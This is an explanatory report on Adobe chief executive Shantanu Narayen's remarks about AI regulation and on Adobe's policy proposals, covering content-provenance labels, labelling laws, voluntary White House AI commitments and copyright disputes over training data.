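# Shantanu Narayen's positions on AI regulation and Adobe's policy proposals

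## What has Narayen himself said about regulating AI?

Adobe is a software company in San Jose, California, whose programs are used in most professional work with pictures, video and print. It began in the early 1980s with PostScript, a language that connected computers to printers, and later created the PDF format. Today it sells Photoshop for images, Illustrator for drawing and Premiere for video. It also has a large business in marketing software, which companies use to distribute advertising and measure its results.

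Generative AI, which produces new text, images, video or sound on request, both helps and threatens Adobe's customers. It takes over tedious work and lets people with no training make a usable picture. Adobe launched Firefly, its family of generative models, in March 2023. According to Narayen, customers adopted Generative Fill, a Photoshop feature that adds or replaces parts of a photograph, more widely than any feature before it. But a client who can type a request may no longer need an illustrator. Adobe's policy post *Creativity is a fundamentally human trait* (April 2026) opens with the warning that AI could "upend the very creative economy it depends on." Adobe also has to worry about its own sales, since Stan (2026), in *Adobe just handed Photoshop to someone who has never run it*, called the creative tools the part of the business most directly exposed to generative models.

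Shantanu Narayen is an engineer who grew up in Hyderabad. He worked at Apple and Silicon Graphics, co-founded the photo-sharing start-up Pictra, and joined Adobe in 1998. He became chief executive in late 2007 and chair in 2017. His best-known decision was to stop selling Photoshop in a box and rent it by subscription, which many customers opposed. In March 2026 Adobe announced that he would step down once the board had found a successor. On 3 September Adobe (2026) named Anil Chakravarthy, who ran the marketing-software side, as chief executive from 1 December, when Narayen is to become executive chair.

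Narayen has mostly left the detailed policy argument to Adobe's lawyers. Dana Rao, then general counsel, made the company's case in 2023, and Louise Pentland, now chief legal officer, has described to IT Brief New Zealand her conversations with government agencies around the world. Narayen's own remarks come from podcasts and conferences, where interviewers mostly asked about products, jobs and management. Law comes up in passing, along with what companies owe the public, what viewers should check for themselves, and whether AI helps artists or displaces them. Those subjects are separate from regulation, since a chief executive can say his company must act responsibly without saying what the law should require.

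### 2023: uncertain law and a warning against haste

At Adobe's customer conference in March 2023, Narayen said that AI and machine learning "require a thoughtful approach" (Nair, 2023, *Adobe to pay creators using its AI tools*). Soon afterward, a Stanford engineering student questioned him from the audience of a business-school interview, whose transcript Luna (2023) published on 1 May. The student asked how Adobe could keep releasing products when lawsuits were under way and nobody had settled who owned the material going into AI models or the pictures coming out.

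Narayen said he had spent as much time on the law as on the engineering. He mentioned the copyright concepts of derivative works, which are based on older works, and transformative works, which change the original's purpose or character. "You've got to understand where the law is going to head," he said. Because part of the law was uncertain, a company had to "be clear about which lines you're not going to cross." His example was that Adobe had not trained Firefly on Behance, its site where creative professionals show their work.

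In these remarks, Narayen treated the law as something a business forecasts, much as it forecasts demand. He did not say how judges or legislators should decide, and when asked about the lack of rules, he described Adobe's conduct. He also told the audience that some people would use the technology to do harm, and that this was "a responsibility that a company like Adobe has to just take." He reasoned that if Adobe ignored the problem, somebody else would experiment with the technology anyway.

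Narayen was much firmer about creativity. He said generative AI would "augment human ingenuity and not replace it," though he limited the claim to his own professional lifetime. He thought very few people would describe an idea completely and accept whatever the AI produced. Most would use AI to get past the blank page, then go through the usual stages of editing and production. He made this forecast within weeks of Firefly's launch, and he had an interest in that workflow continuing because Adobe sells the tools for it.

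Narayen came closest to taking a position on regulation in an August 2023 interview with the Economic Times, an Indian business newspaper. According to a one-paragraph summary, which the blog factsonews reposted from the paper's technology feed, he warned against rushing to regulate AI and so limiting its progress. The summary doesn't quote him or name a bill, country or type of rule. He is unlikely to have meant every law about AI, because Rao was asking Congress that same year for a new federal right for artists. The warning fits better with a preference for voluntary commitments over legislation, since Adobe joined the White House's voluntary AI safety commitments in September 2023. Without his original wording, the summary is evidence only that he generally disliked haste in regulating AI.

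### 2024: who has to check the picture?

Washington Post Live, the newspaper's events business, advertised its conversation with Narayen on 5 March 2024 by citing "fresh calls for regulation." According to NAB Amplify, a publication of the American broadcasters' trade show, the talk was mainly about responsibility for deception. Geoffrey Fowler, the Post's technology columnist, observed that people had been faking pictures in Photoshop for decades and asked what generative AI changed. Narayen said it made this easier and faster, so it was "incumbent on all of us who are creating tools," and on distributors such as the Post, to record how a piece of content was made.

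Narayen then said that people still had to be trained to look at Content Credentials, which Adobe and its partners had already built. These are signed data attached to a file that can show who made it and whether AI was involved. Fowler objected that Adobe had been selling AI-generated images of the war between Israel and Gaza, and had defended this by pointing out that they were labeled. Fowler asked whether this proved that the public was unprepared. Narayen conceded that the consumer was "not solely responsible" and said that creators and distributors also had a role. He also distinguished creative content, which Adobe offers, from editorial content, which it does not. He said that people had passed one off as the other, and that Adobe had to moderate or remove such images.

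Fowler also asked about people who mean to deceive. "The good guys are going to want to put content credentials in," Narayen replied, and he said further public education would help with the rest. NAB Amplify's writer thought this was no real answer, but there is some logic in it. If honest publishers label nearly everything and viewers learn to expect a label, a missing label becomes a reason for suspicion and liars gain nothing by leaving it off. Until labelling is close to universal, though, viewers will have no reason to suspect a picture just because it lacks a label.

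It would have been natural for Narayen to ask for a law here, since people who intend to deceive won't volunteer. Instead, he predicted that "companies and governments will work together to have the right thing happen." He did not say what the right thing was or which part of it was up to governments.

Two months later, Narayen gave his fullest interview on these subjects to Nilay Patel of The Verge's podcast Decoder. In the transcript, reposted in tecknowloggy's *Why Adobe CEO Shantanu Narayen is confident we’ll all adapt to AI* (2024), Patel asked whether he worried that anybody can use an image generator to imitate an artist's distinctive style, making that distinctiveness worthless. Narayen mentioned the FAIR Act, Adobe's proposal to let artists sue over AI impersonation, but only as something Patel had already discussed with Rao and others, and he did not explain it or argue for it.

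Narayen described private contractual arrangements that determine who carries the legal risk. A Photoshop user who uploads a picture so that the software can match its style must vouch for having the rights to it. Adobe indemnifies Firefly customers, promising to cover certain legal claims against them. For other companies' models inside Adobe's products, he said many customers tell Adobe they will "take the responsibility" themselves. He expected that "at some point, the courts will opine on" the underlying dispute over training data.

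Narayen did criticise some competitors as "not completely transparent yet" about their data and about whether they had scraped the internet. Given that view, and because Adobe licenses its material, he had an obvious reason to want a disclosure law, but he said only that the matter would "play out in the industry."

Patel next asked whether, in an election year, there was any capability Adobe would refuse to build. Narayen talked about provenance, the record of where content came from, and said Adobe had been working with governments on it. He compared Content Credentials to the nutrition label on food, but conceded that not everybody reads those labels. Patel called the idea a little naive because voters in a superheated election would not stop to look for a label. Narayen then compared it to the HTTPS marking that shows shoppers a website's connection is secure, but granted most of Patel's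 point. He said that when consumers would care, and how many of them would, was "an unsolved problem," and that if Patel had other ideas, "we're all ears."

Narayen's comparisons to nutrition labels and secure connections point to different policies. Food companies print nutrition labels because the law requires them to, while secure connections spread mostly because browser makers and payment companies insisted on them, without a general statute. He made both comparisons within a few minutes and never said whether a label on a photograph should be compulsory.

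Asked a second time about a red line, Narayen named two things Adobe had restricted, counterfeit currency and pornography. He again treated the limit as Adobe's to set, calling the choice "a judgment call" that the company would keep refining.

### 2025 and 2026: other openings

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman interviewed Narayen for the podcast Masters of Scale around the time Hoffman's book *Superagency* came out in January 2025. Hoffman asked which main AI challenges Narayen would have to help "Adobe and the world navigate." Narayen began with "unintended consequences" but named none that the world outside Adobe would have to deal with. Within a sentence he had moved on to acquiring companies, staying agile and showing investors that Adobe would be a winner from AI.

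In the Stanford, Decoder and Masters of Scale transcripts, Narayen does not discuss catastrophic risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause mass death or escape human control. Patel's question about red lines and Hoffman's about challenges both gave him a chance to raise it. He did bring up AGI, a common name for AI with human-level general ability, in the Hoffman interview, but only to say that Hoffman had spent more time on where it was heading. Nobody asked him about catastrophic risk directly, so its absence is weak evidence of what he thinks. When he could choose which dangers to discuss, he talked about copyright, deception and Adobe's competitive position.

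Narayen also acknowledged the apprehension of Hollywood scriptwriters and actors, including over "what that likeness is." He said the genie was out of the bottle and expected the large studios to be "at the forefront of determining what they do." He left the outcome to the studios, which employ the performers, and did not mention the proposed federal right against AI impersonation, which Adobe had publicly supported for well over a year.

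In India he spoke more readily about what a country might do. At WAVES, the Indian government's media summit in Mumbai, he said on 1 May 2025 that AI would supercharge creativity by enhancing human imagination, according to The Week's *Creativity not software code to be main driver of India's economy* (2025). Business Today's *'Not software, but imagination'* (2025) reported him as saying that India was poised to lead with ethical AI practices, and that models trained on the country's own languages and history could bring a new "digital sovereignty." These remarks are more about industrial policy than regulation, since they concern what India should build and leave the ethical practices undefined.

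He went a little further at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, in a conversation with Sunil Bharti Mittal, the founder of Bharti Enterprises. Infinity Compliance's *AI advantage in the next few years, cannot just be the model*, a repost of a news story, reports him as saying that India must take a leading role on data, privacy, security and trust as well as on models. He also said that companies such as Adobe must lead on content authenticity because they help produce the "world's content," though the rest of that point is in the reporter's words. As reported, he put the duty on toolmakers and did not say whether anyone should enforce it. The setting probably encouraged warmth towards the hosts, since Adobe was also offering free software and a curriculum to 15,000 Indian schools and 500 colleges in support of a government jobs plan.

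Asked in the same conversation whether the leading AI companies keep commercial control in their own hands, Narayen described the contest between proprietary and open approaches as an "inevitable challenge." He called for companies "to behave differently" and adopt open standards, as Adobe had with PDF, but did not mention competition law.

### The question artists ask

Narayen's most constant theme, that AI aids human creativity, has also drawn the sharpest criticism. In May 2024, days after the Decoder interview, the photography news site PetaPixel published *Adobe's CEO is Just Not on the Same Wavelength as Artists*. The article argues that by "better" Narayen means more prolific, in effect "a more productive cog", while photographers and illustrators want to know whether they will still have work. It blames his position more than his character, because the head of a listed company answers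 to shareholders and needs new customers, even if the product that attracts them makes existing ones disposable.

PetaPixel's main evidence is an exchange from the Washington Post event, in which Fowler asked what Narayen would tell creative professionals who feared that Adobe was trying to replace them. Narayen said that Adobe had always helped people to be more productive and more creative, and that creatives who use AI "are going to replace potentially people who don't use AI." He added that young creatives should equip themselves with everything available. According to telecomlive's *People who use AI will replace those who don’t*, Narayen, then 62, later told the Economic Times much the same and compared the change to the arrival of computers.

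The criticism holds for that exchange. Fowler asked whether software would take an artist's job, and Narayen answered that another artist with the software might. The two fears call for different remedies. If the danger is a better-equipped rival, training artists is a sensible response, and Adobe sells or gives away that training. If clients need fewer artists, training won't bring the commissions back, and the remedies to debate are payment for training data, protection of style or support for people who lose work. Narayen did tell Hoffman that automation "introduces way more jobs, and it disrupts some," and that he hoped AI would do the same, but he gave no figures for creative work.

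PetaPixel goes too far, however, in concluding that his interviews have never been about human creativity. When Patel suggested that Adobe's tools pull artists towards commerce, Narayen objected that many people use them purely to express themselves, not to make money. He also admitted that a flood of similar content makes it harder for anyone to stand out. He said "the challenge for a creative" was to give a piece of work "soul" among the lookalikes. Narayen mentioned Rao in answer to Patel's next question, which was about software that copies the soul as well.

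## What labelling rules does Adobe want, and do the labels work?

Narayen left open whether provenance labels should be compulsory, but Dana Rao, speaking for Adobe, had already told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that Congress should write provenance requirements into AI law and stop platforms from removing the information. Since then, Europe, California and several Asian governments have passed labelling rules, and Adobe has begun attaching labels that its customers can't switch off.

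### How a label gets onto a picture, and how it comes off

In 2019, Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a coalition that promotes provenance labels, with The New York Times Company and Twitter. In 2021, Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others formed a separate body, C2PA, which writes the technical standard for these labels. Labels built to that standard are called Content Credentials, and Adobe first put them into Photoshop in 2021, according to Digiday.

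When an illustrator asks Firefly for a picture of a lighthouse, Firefly writes a short record to go with the file. According to Adobe's labelling FAQ, this record may include the application, the AI model, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated the whole picture or only modified it. The software also computes a hash of the image data, a string of characters that changes if even one pixel does. It adds the hash to the record and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key, which a certificate ties to a named company.

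The illustrator then opens the lighthouse picture in Photoshop and uses Generative Fill to add a boat. Photoshop writes a second record that refers to the first, computes a new hash and signs again. If she has turned on the optional Content Credentials, the file can also carry her name and a list of her ordinary edits.

Anyone who has the file can check it with a tool such as Adobe's Inspect. The tool recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It then uses the signer's public key to test the signature, and checks whether the certificate belongs to a trusted signer. If somebody edited the image without adding a record, the hashes won't match. A pass means that the record is intact and came from the named signer, but not that the image shows something real.

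Finally, she posts the picture on social media. Platforms usually shrink and recompress uploads, and many discard the embedded data in the process. Viewers then can't tell the picture from one that never had a record. A screenshot also loses the record. The platform could read the record before discarding it and show a notice beside the post, but Adobe's FAQ says platforms decide whether and how to do so.

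An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is made of slight changes to the pixels. It can survive compression and often a screenshot, though heavy editing may destroy it. It holds very little information, typically an identifier that a service uses to find the full record in a database. Adobe's Content Authenticity app, which entered public testing in spring 2025, adds such a watermark. Creative Boom's *Why I think Adobe's approach to AI is worth supporting* reports from a demonstration that the mark should survive even a photograph of the photograph, but describes no test. Google also combines the two methods. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes the company's SynthID watermark alongside its work on C2PA.

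AI detectors are models trained on real and synthetic images to estimate from the pixels how likely it is that AI produced a picture. Of these tools, only detectors can help with an unlabelled fake whose maker won't cooperate. But they give a probability, they sometimes flag real pictures and miss synthetic ones, and they can't identify the author or list the edits.

### What Rao asked Congress for

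In *Written Testimony of Dana Rao*, Rao (2023) asked Congress to include "provenance requirements in AI legislation for everyone that makes, uses, and distributes content." He also wanted it to require every platform that receives an attribution to maintain it, so that artists get credit when their work circulates. For copyright, he said, an artist who paints over AI output will have to prove which parts are her own, and a signed edit history could help her do it.

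The request about platforms is sensible because signing files achieves little if the next company to handle them deletes the signatures. That company has no strong reason of its own to preserve them, so a legal duty would help. The broader request is much less developed. Read literally, it covers a tourist posting a snapshot. Rao offered no size threshold, penalty or exemption, and he didn't discuss photographers who need to stay anonymous. Adobe's automatic record partly addresses the concern about anonymity, because the details its FAQ lists don't include the user's name.

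Rao's third proposal was the "Do Not Train" tag. An artist ticks a box, and the software stores her preference in the file's Content Credentials. Crawlers, the programs that gather material from the web for AI training, are supposed to read the tag and skip the file.

Senator Chris Coons asked whether Congress should mandate an option of this kind. According to Fox Business' *Adobe tells Congress to give artists the right to block AI*, Rao saw an opportunity for Congress "to mandate the carrying of a tag like that" wherever the content goes. A platform could carry the tag while an AI developer ignored it. Rao said only that "industry and government support" could ensure that crawlers respect the tag, which might mean a statute or just encouragement. The headline's "right to block AI" goes further than Rao's quoted words.

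AI companies have no duty to obey the tag, and few have agreed to honour it. Andy Parsons, who runs content authenticity at Adobe, told a Creative Boom writer whose travel Adobe had paid for that no other AI company had promised to respect it. Adobe's *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference* (2025) listed two supporters that September: Spawning, a company that handles artists' opt-outs, and Adobe's own Firefly.

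The tag also has drawbacks for artists. Adobe's help page says that tagged work can't go on Adobe Stock, its marketplace for licensed pictures, because Firefly trains on that collection. The artist must also supply a verified name or connect a social media account. And because the tag is stored in the Content Credentials, it is lost wherever a platform strips them, unless a watermark leads the crawler back to the record. Ben Zhao's team at the University of Chicago has two tools that don't depend on AI companies' cooperation. IT Brew's *Adobe's Content Authenticity app offers nutritional label to hungry LLMs* (2024) describes both: Glaze makes barely visible changes to a picture to mislead AI models, and Nightshade corrupts what a model learns from pictures taken without consent.

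### What the law requires in December 2026

Governments have adopted much of what Rao asked toolmakers to do. They have been slower to put duties on platforms.

| Rule | Status | Who has to label | Must platforms keep labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December | Providers of generative AI; those who publish deepfakes | No specific duty |
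| California AI Transparency Act | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative AI with over a million monthly users | Large platforms, from 1 January 2027 |
| India's amended IT Rules | Apply since 20 February 2026 | Online services that let people create synthetic media | Yes |
| China's labelling measures | Apply since 1 September 2025 | Covered AI and online service providers | Yes, and they must check for them |
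| US COPIED Act | Senate bill, not law | Would let creators attach provenance data | Would forbid removal |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the July 2026 law postponing other parts of the Act kept the August date for these duties. The one concession was for generative systems already on the market, which got four extra months to start marking, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Pictures made before August need no label, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

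People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is AI-generated. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that the Act places these duties on "deployers" in general and doesn't single out platforms. So Article 50 requires the labels Rao wanted but doesn't guarantee that anyone downstream will preserve them.

A voluntary code explains how companies can comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a layered approach in which signatories combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks, so that one can survive if the other is lost. By 18 November 2026 the European Commission counted 266 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Getty Images. Adobe is not on the list. It must obey Article 50 whether or not it signs, and not signing is no evidence of a breach. Its absence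 is still odd, because it had asked lawmakers for provenance rules three years earlier.

Of the Western laws, California's comes closest to Rao's request. It requires large providers to embed their name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier in AI-generated pictures, video and sound, which is nearly the same list as in Adobe's own FAQ. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start to August 2026 and added requirements for large platforms, which matter most for Rao's argument. From January 2027, these platforms must detect standard provenance data, let users inspect it and, where technically feasible, refrain from knowingly stripping it. Requirements for camera makers start in 2028.

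India's rules require both visible labels and embedded data. Large platforms must also ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic and check the answer. In China, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), distributors must look for the embedded label and display a notice, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge the label.

Senators introduced the COPIED Act in July 2024 and again in April 2025. It would prohibit removing provenance information for deceptive or commercial purposes. It would also bar companies from training AI on covered work that carries such information unless the owner consents. This second rule would supply the legal force the Do Not Train tag lacks, and it goes beyond anything in Rao's testimony.

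In August 2026, Adobe began gradually rolling out automatic C2PA data across its creative, document and marketing software, according to its *Generative AI content transparency* FAQ. Adobe says it is doing this to comply with the California and EU laws, and that customers cannot disable the data on "qualifying content." Adobe does not add a visible label automatically.

### Do the labels reach anyone?

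Adobe usually measures progress by membership. Rao counted 1,500 CAI members in July 2023, Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework* (2024) reports more than 2,500 in March 2024, and Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* reports more than 6,000 in June 2026. This fourfold growth in three years shows that many organisations like the idea, but not that readers see the labels, since joining is free and members don't have to display any.

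In two tests, social platforms left most AI-generated posts unlabelled. For the Washington Post article *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real* (2025), Kevin Schaul made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. Only YouTube told users the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few viewers look. One video is a small sample, but a larger audit had a similar result. Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on several major platforms and reported in *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (2025) that only about 30% received a label.

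Both tests predate the European and Californian rules, so they show what platforms did when labelling was voluntary. They are good evidence for Rao's view that platforms needed legal pressure. It will be clearer whether that pressure works once California's platform duty has been in force for a while.

Labels that reach viewers can still mislead them. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues, including Parsons of Adobe, tested this with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Provenance information often made participants doubt deceptive images and videos, as intended. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also came to disbelieve honest material. This is a serious problem because provenance records often break in transit.

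The wording of a label also matters. Altay and Gilardi, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), ran two experiments with 4,976 participants. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered people's belief in it and their willingness to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole headline. If people made the same assumption about photographs, the label would hurt a photographer who had used AI only to remove a speck of dust.

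### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

In November 2026 the Times, one of the CAI's original partners, acted on that fear by telling freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments (Deck, *The New York Times prohibits Adobe Photoshop 2027 for freelance photographers*, 24 November 2026). A spokesperson confirmed the instruction, according to Editor and Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns*. The newspaper's email to photographers warned that the new features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and could leave data "identifying photographs as AI-generated" (quoted in Slashdot, *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features*, 2026).

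The New York Times' restriction covers Photoshop version 28.0.0 and later updates, so photographers can keep using the previous release. Their files may still carry labels, though, because Adobe began adding the data to its apps in August. It is also hard to tell which tools will trigger a label. In an earlier case, a user of Lightroom, Adobe's photo organiser and editor, complained that pictures edited with Generative Remove still carried the AI label even with Content Credentials turned off. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*, a moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was by design and suggested Heal, a retouching tool that doesn't generate anything.

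Adobe's automatic label does little to distinguish minor edits from major ones. Adobe's FAQ separates wholly generated pictures from modified ones, but its list of recorded details doesn't include how much changed. A photographer who erases dust and a propagandist who adds a tank could both get the label "modified using generative AI." Article 50 makes an exception for AI that merely assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the original. Adobe could perhaps use that exception to label less, though California's law may give it less freedom to do so, and a company selling one program worldwide has good reason to follow the strictest rule.

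Narayen had predicted in 2024 that "the good guys" would want credentials on their work. The Times, which has strict rules on photo editing, instead told its photographers to avoid the software so that their pictures wouldn't get the label. It was objecting to a crude description of its pictures, and could still support provenance in general. But if careful publishers keep labels off their files while careless ones leave them on, readers will be misled by both the labelled and the unlabelled pictures.

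### Forgery and self-interest

Zhao's more basic doubt is whether Content Credentials can establish that a person made an image at all. He told IT Brew that users can copy an AI-generated picture and paste it into Photoshop. The signature would then accurately record what happened in Photoshop but miss what happened before. According to Fast Company Middle East, Adobe's answer is to flag imported media that AI might already have influenced. This prevents a false certificate of human origin but also casts suspicion on imported work made without AI.

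Signing inside the camera closes some of this gap, but it has failed too. In September 2025 Nikon, a CAI member, suspended its authenticity service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got a Z6III camera to sign a picture it had not taken, by using its multiple-exposure mode to bring in an outside image. The system can respond to a breach by revoking certificates, but only after somebody reports it. Signatures also don't protect against false captions on authentic photographs.

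Adobe also stands to gain from rules built around a standard it helped to start. Rao replied that C2PA is open and free for anyone to implement, and Google's and Microsoft's involvement makes it hard to describe the standard as a way for Adobe to charge other companies. A commercial advantage is more plausible with Do Not Train. Adobe says it trains Firefly on licensed and other permitted material, so its rivals would lose far more data than Adobe would if every developer had to obey the tag. Creative Boom's writer imagines courts shutting down unlicensed scraping and leaving Adobe "in prime position to set terms", and counts this as a hopeful outcome for artists, which it may well be. Adobe's interest in such a rule is a reason to read its proposals closely, but artists who want their work left out of training share that interest.

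## What duties on AI models has Adobe accepted or resisted?

Besides requiring labels on AI-generated images, governments can require developers to test their models, protect them from theft or account for their training data. Adobe accepted some duties of this kind on 12 September 2023, when it joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments along with Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Seven other companies, including OpenAI and Google, had made similar promises in July.

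### Eight promises to the White House

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* list eight promises. Companies agreed to test models before release, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model). They also agreed to label AI-generated sound and pictures, report what their models can and can't do, research harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

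Much of this suits a chatbot better than an image generator. The testing is supposed to check whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build, finds security flaws in software or copies itself. Companies must examine these dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case," so Adobe could reasonably concentrate on fake news photographs, sexual images and racial stereotypes.

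Where the promises mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful" than the best model the company had already produced. The July version had instead used the industry's frontier as the threshold, which Firefly might never have passed. Under the September wording, any clearly better version of Firefly would count. But nobody defined "more powerful" for an image generator, so it is hard to say whether the promises covered the first commercial version of Firefly, which Adobe released the day after signing.

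The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House called the promises "an important bridge to government action." The European and Californian labelling laws now cover much of the promise about AI-generated pictures. The wording is unclear about whether a foreign or state law ends the promise, but Adobe has to obey those laws either way.

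Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* noted that the promises were not legally binding, and the White House set up no system for checking on them. Rao told Axios he was "really excited to see the White House step in" and talked about the Content Authenticity Initiative. Adobe also used the occasion to urge the other signers to support its FAIR Act. These remarks suggest that Adobe valued the pledge mainly as support for projects it already had.

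President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments that the companies had made to the Biden administration.

### Adobe's score

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no points and looked for evidence that each of 16 companies had met them, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every point, agreed about three quarters of the time, and settled their disagreements with their co-authors.

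Adobe earned 11 points, or 36.7%, against an average of 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%. Several companies tied with Adobe, and only Apple did worse.

| Promise | What it could mean for an image tool | Adobe's points |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Trying to make Firefly produce deceptive, sexual or prejudiced pictures | 0 of 3 |
| Share information about risks | Warning other companies and officials about a new way around the filters | 1 of 4 |
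| Protect model weights | Preventing a thief from running Firefly without its filters | 0 of 3 |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Paying researchers who get past the filters | 1 of 2 |
| Label AI-generated sound and pictures | Attaching Content Credentials | 4 of 4 |
| Report abilities and limits | Publishing test results with each major Firefly model | 3 of 7 |
| Research harms to society | Studying bias in the pictures and protecting children | 1 of 4 |
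| Help with society's greatest challenges | Training students and workers to use AI | 1 of 3 |

Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling, many because they made no sound or image models and so had nothing to label. Adobe got its marks for having working tools to attach and check Content Credentials.

The zeros are harder to interpret, since they mean only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Adobe red-teams Firefly, meaning that its staff attack the model to find failures, but they withheld the point for internal testing because Adobe had not made clear which risks it tested for. This looks harsh, because the range of risks was scored separately, and Amazon received the testing point for saying that its staff red-teamed its models by hand. With that point Adobe would have scored 40%, still well below average. On weight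 security, 11 of the 16 companies got nothing, and a company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences.

Adobe has less of an excuse on reporting, because the companies did promise to publish reports on significant new models, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The researchers found lists of Firefly's known limitations and prohibited uses, but no safety evaluations or adversarial test results. If later versions of Firefly counted as more powerful than the one Adobe had when it signed, which seems likely, Adobe had not fully kept this promise by the end of 2024.

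### Over-regulation and access to data

Adobe's lawyers have been more cautious about rules on how companies build AI. As Mitchell (2025) reported in *Adobe's Chief Legal Officer on ethics & trust*, Louise Pentland tells government agencies "not to over-regulate" and thinks that doing so, or stifling the technology, is the worst thing they could do now. Her reason is that technology often moves faster than regulation. She wants rules that can evolve with it, and she credited European regulators with leaving more room for this. She also said Adobe had held itself to "a very ethical standard" before some of the regulations arrived. Narayen reportedly gave a similar warning against haste in 2023.

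Pentland did not name a law she would repeal or weaken. Hardly anyone favours over-regulation, so without an example readers cannot tell whether she opposes compulsory safety testing or just wants governments to update the tests often. Her point about speed is a good argument against writing one year's technical methods into a statute, but a weaker one against a general duty to test a model and publish the results, because a company could meet that duty with whatever methods were current.

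In his July 2023 Senate testimony, Rao said that "governments need to support access to data" because a model trained on too little data makes more mistakes and repeats the prejudices in that data. For example, a model trained only on images of male lawyers will draw lawyers as men, although women make up over half of law graduates.

This shows that developers need a lot of varied data, but not that they should get it for free. If the law required a licence for every image, a few companies with large libraries might end up controlling the business. Adobe Stock holds hundreds of millions of pictures, so for image generators, Rao was defending a freedom that Adobe's rivals needed more than Adobe did. But Adobe also builds text models, and stock photographs are little help with those.

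The legal dispute is about fair use, a rule of US copyright law that sometimes lets people copy protected work without permission. Judges consider the kind of work, how much of it the user copied, the effect on the market for the original, and the purpose of the copying, including whether it transforms the original.

Rao told the senators that using a picture to train a model "would typically be considered a transformative use," because a model is software and very different from a picture. A transformative use is more likely to qualify as fair use, but it doesn't always. He said it was an open question whether fair use would apply if the model then produced something substantially similar to a work it had been trained on, and he expected the courts or Congress to decide.

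He combined this view with the Do Not Train tag and the proposed right against AI impersonation. Under his scheme, developers could generally train on what they found unless an artist objected, and the law would apply when somebody misused the finished model. The CREATOR Act, which Adobe backs, also protects AI developers while giving artists a claim against imitators. But under his scheme, an illustrator who lost commissions to AI pictures that look nothing like hers couldn't sue anyone for impersonation, even if her work had helped to train the model.

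So far, judges have partly agreed with Rao. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but treated its pirated copies separately. eWeek's *Adobe Faces First Major AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) applied that distinction to Adobe's position. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

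In the same month as the Anthropic ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's training on 13 authors' books "highly transformative" and ruled for the company. The record before him contained no evidence of harm to the authors' market (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). In June 2026, the authors asked for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already ruled differently on the question (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

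Both cases concerned text. Illustrators might find it easier to show lost sales, since an image generator can supply the same clients within seconds. A lawsuit by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI may test this. Getty accuses Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs for training, and in April 2026 a judge let most of the case go ahead without ruling on fair use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

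### What went into Firefly

Adobe set itself a stricter standard for Firefly than Rao thought the law required. He testified that Adobe had trained the first model "only on licensed images" from Adobe Stock, and the company told business customers that this made Firefly "commercially safe."

In April 2024 Bloomberg found that other companies' AI tools had generated about 5% of the images used to train Adobe's Firefly, according to The Star's reprint of the report, *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024). Contributors had made these images with programs such as Midjourney, whose developer scraped the web for its own training data, and uploaded them to Adobe Stock.

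Adobe confirmed the figure. A spokesperson said that every picture submitted to Adobe Stock goes through "a rigorous moderation process" to keep out other people's intellectual property, trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names. But Adobe had never made its use of AI-generated pictures clear in its public promotion of Firefly. It had discussed this in online groups for contributors and users, where an employee wrote in June 2023 that the commercial version would exclude them. By September Adobe had decided to include them. Employees who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously said that colleagues had disagreed about the ethics of this since Firefly's early days.

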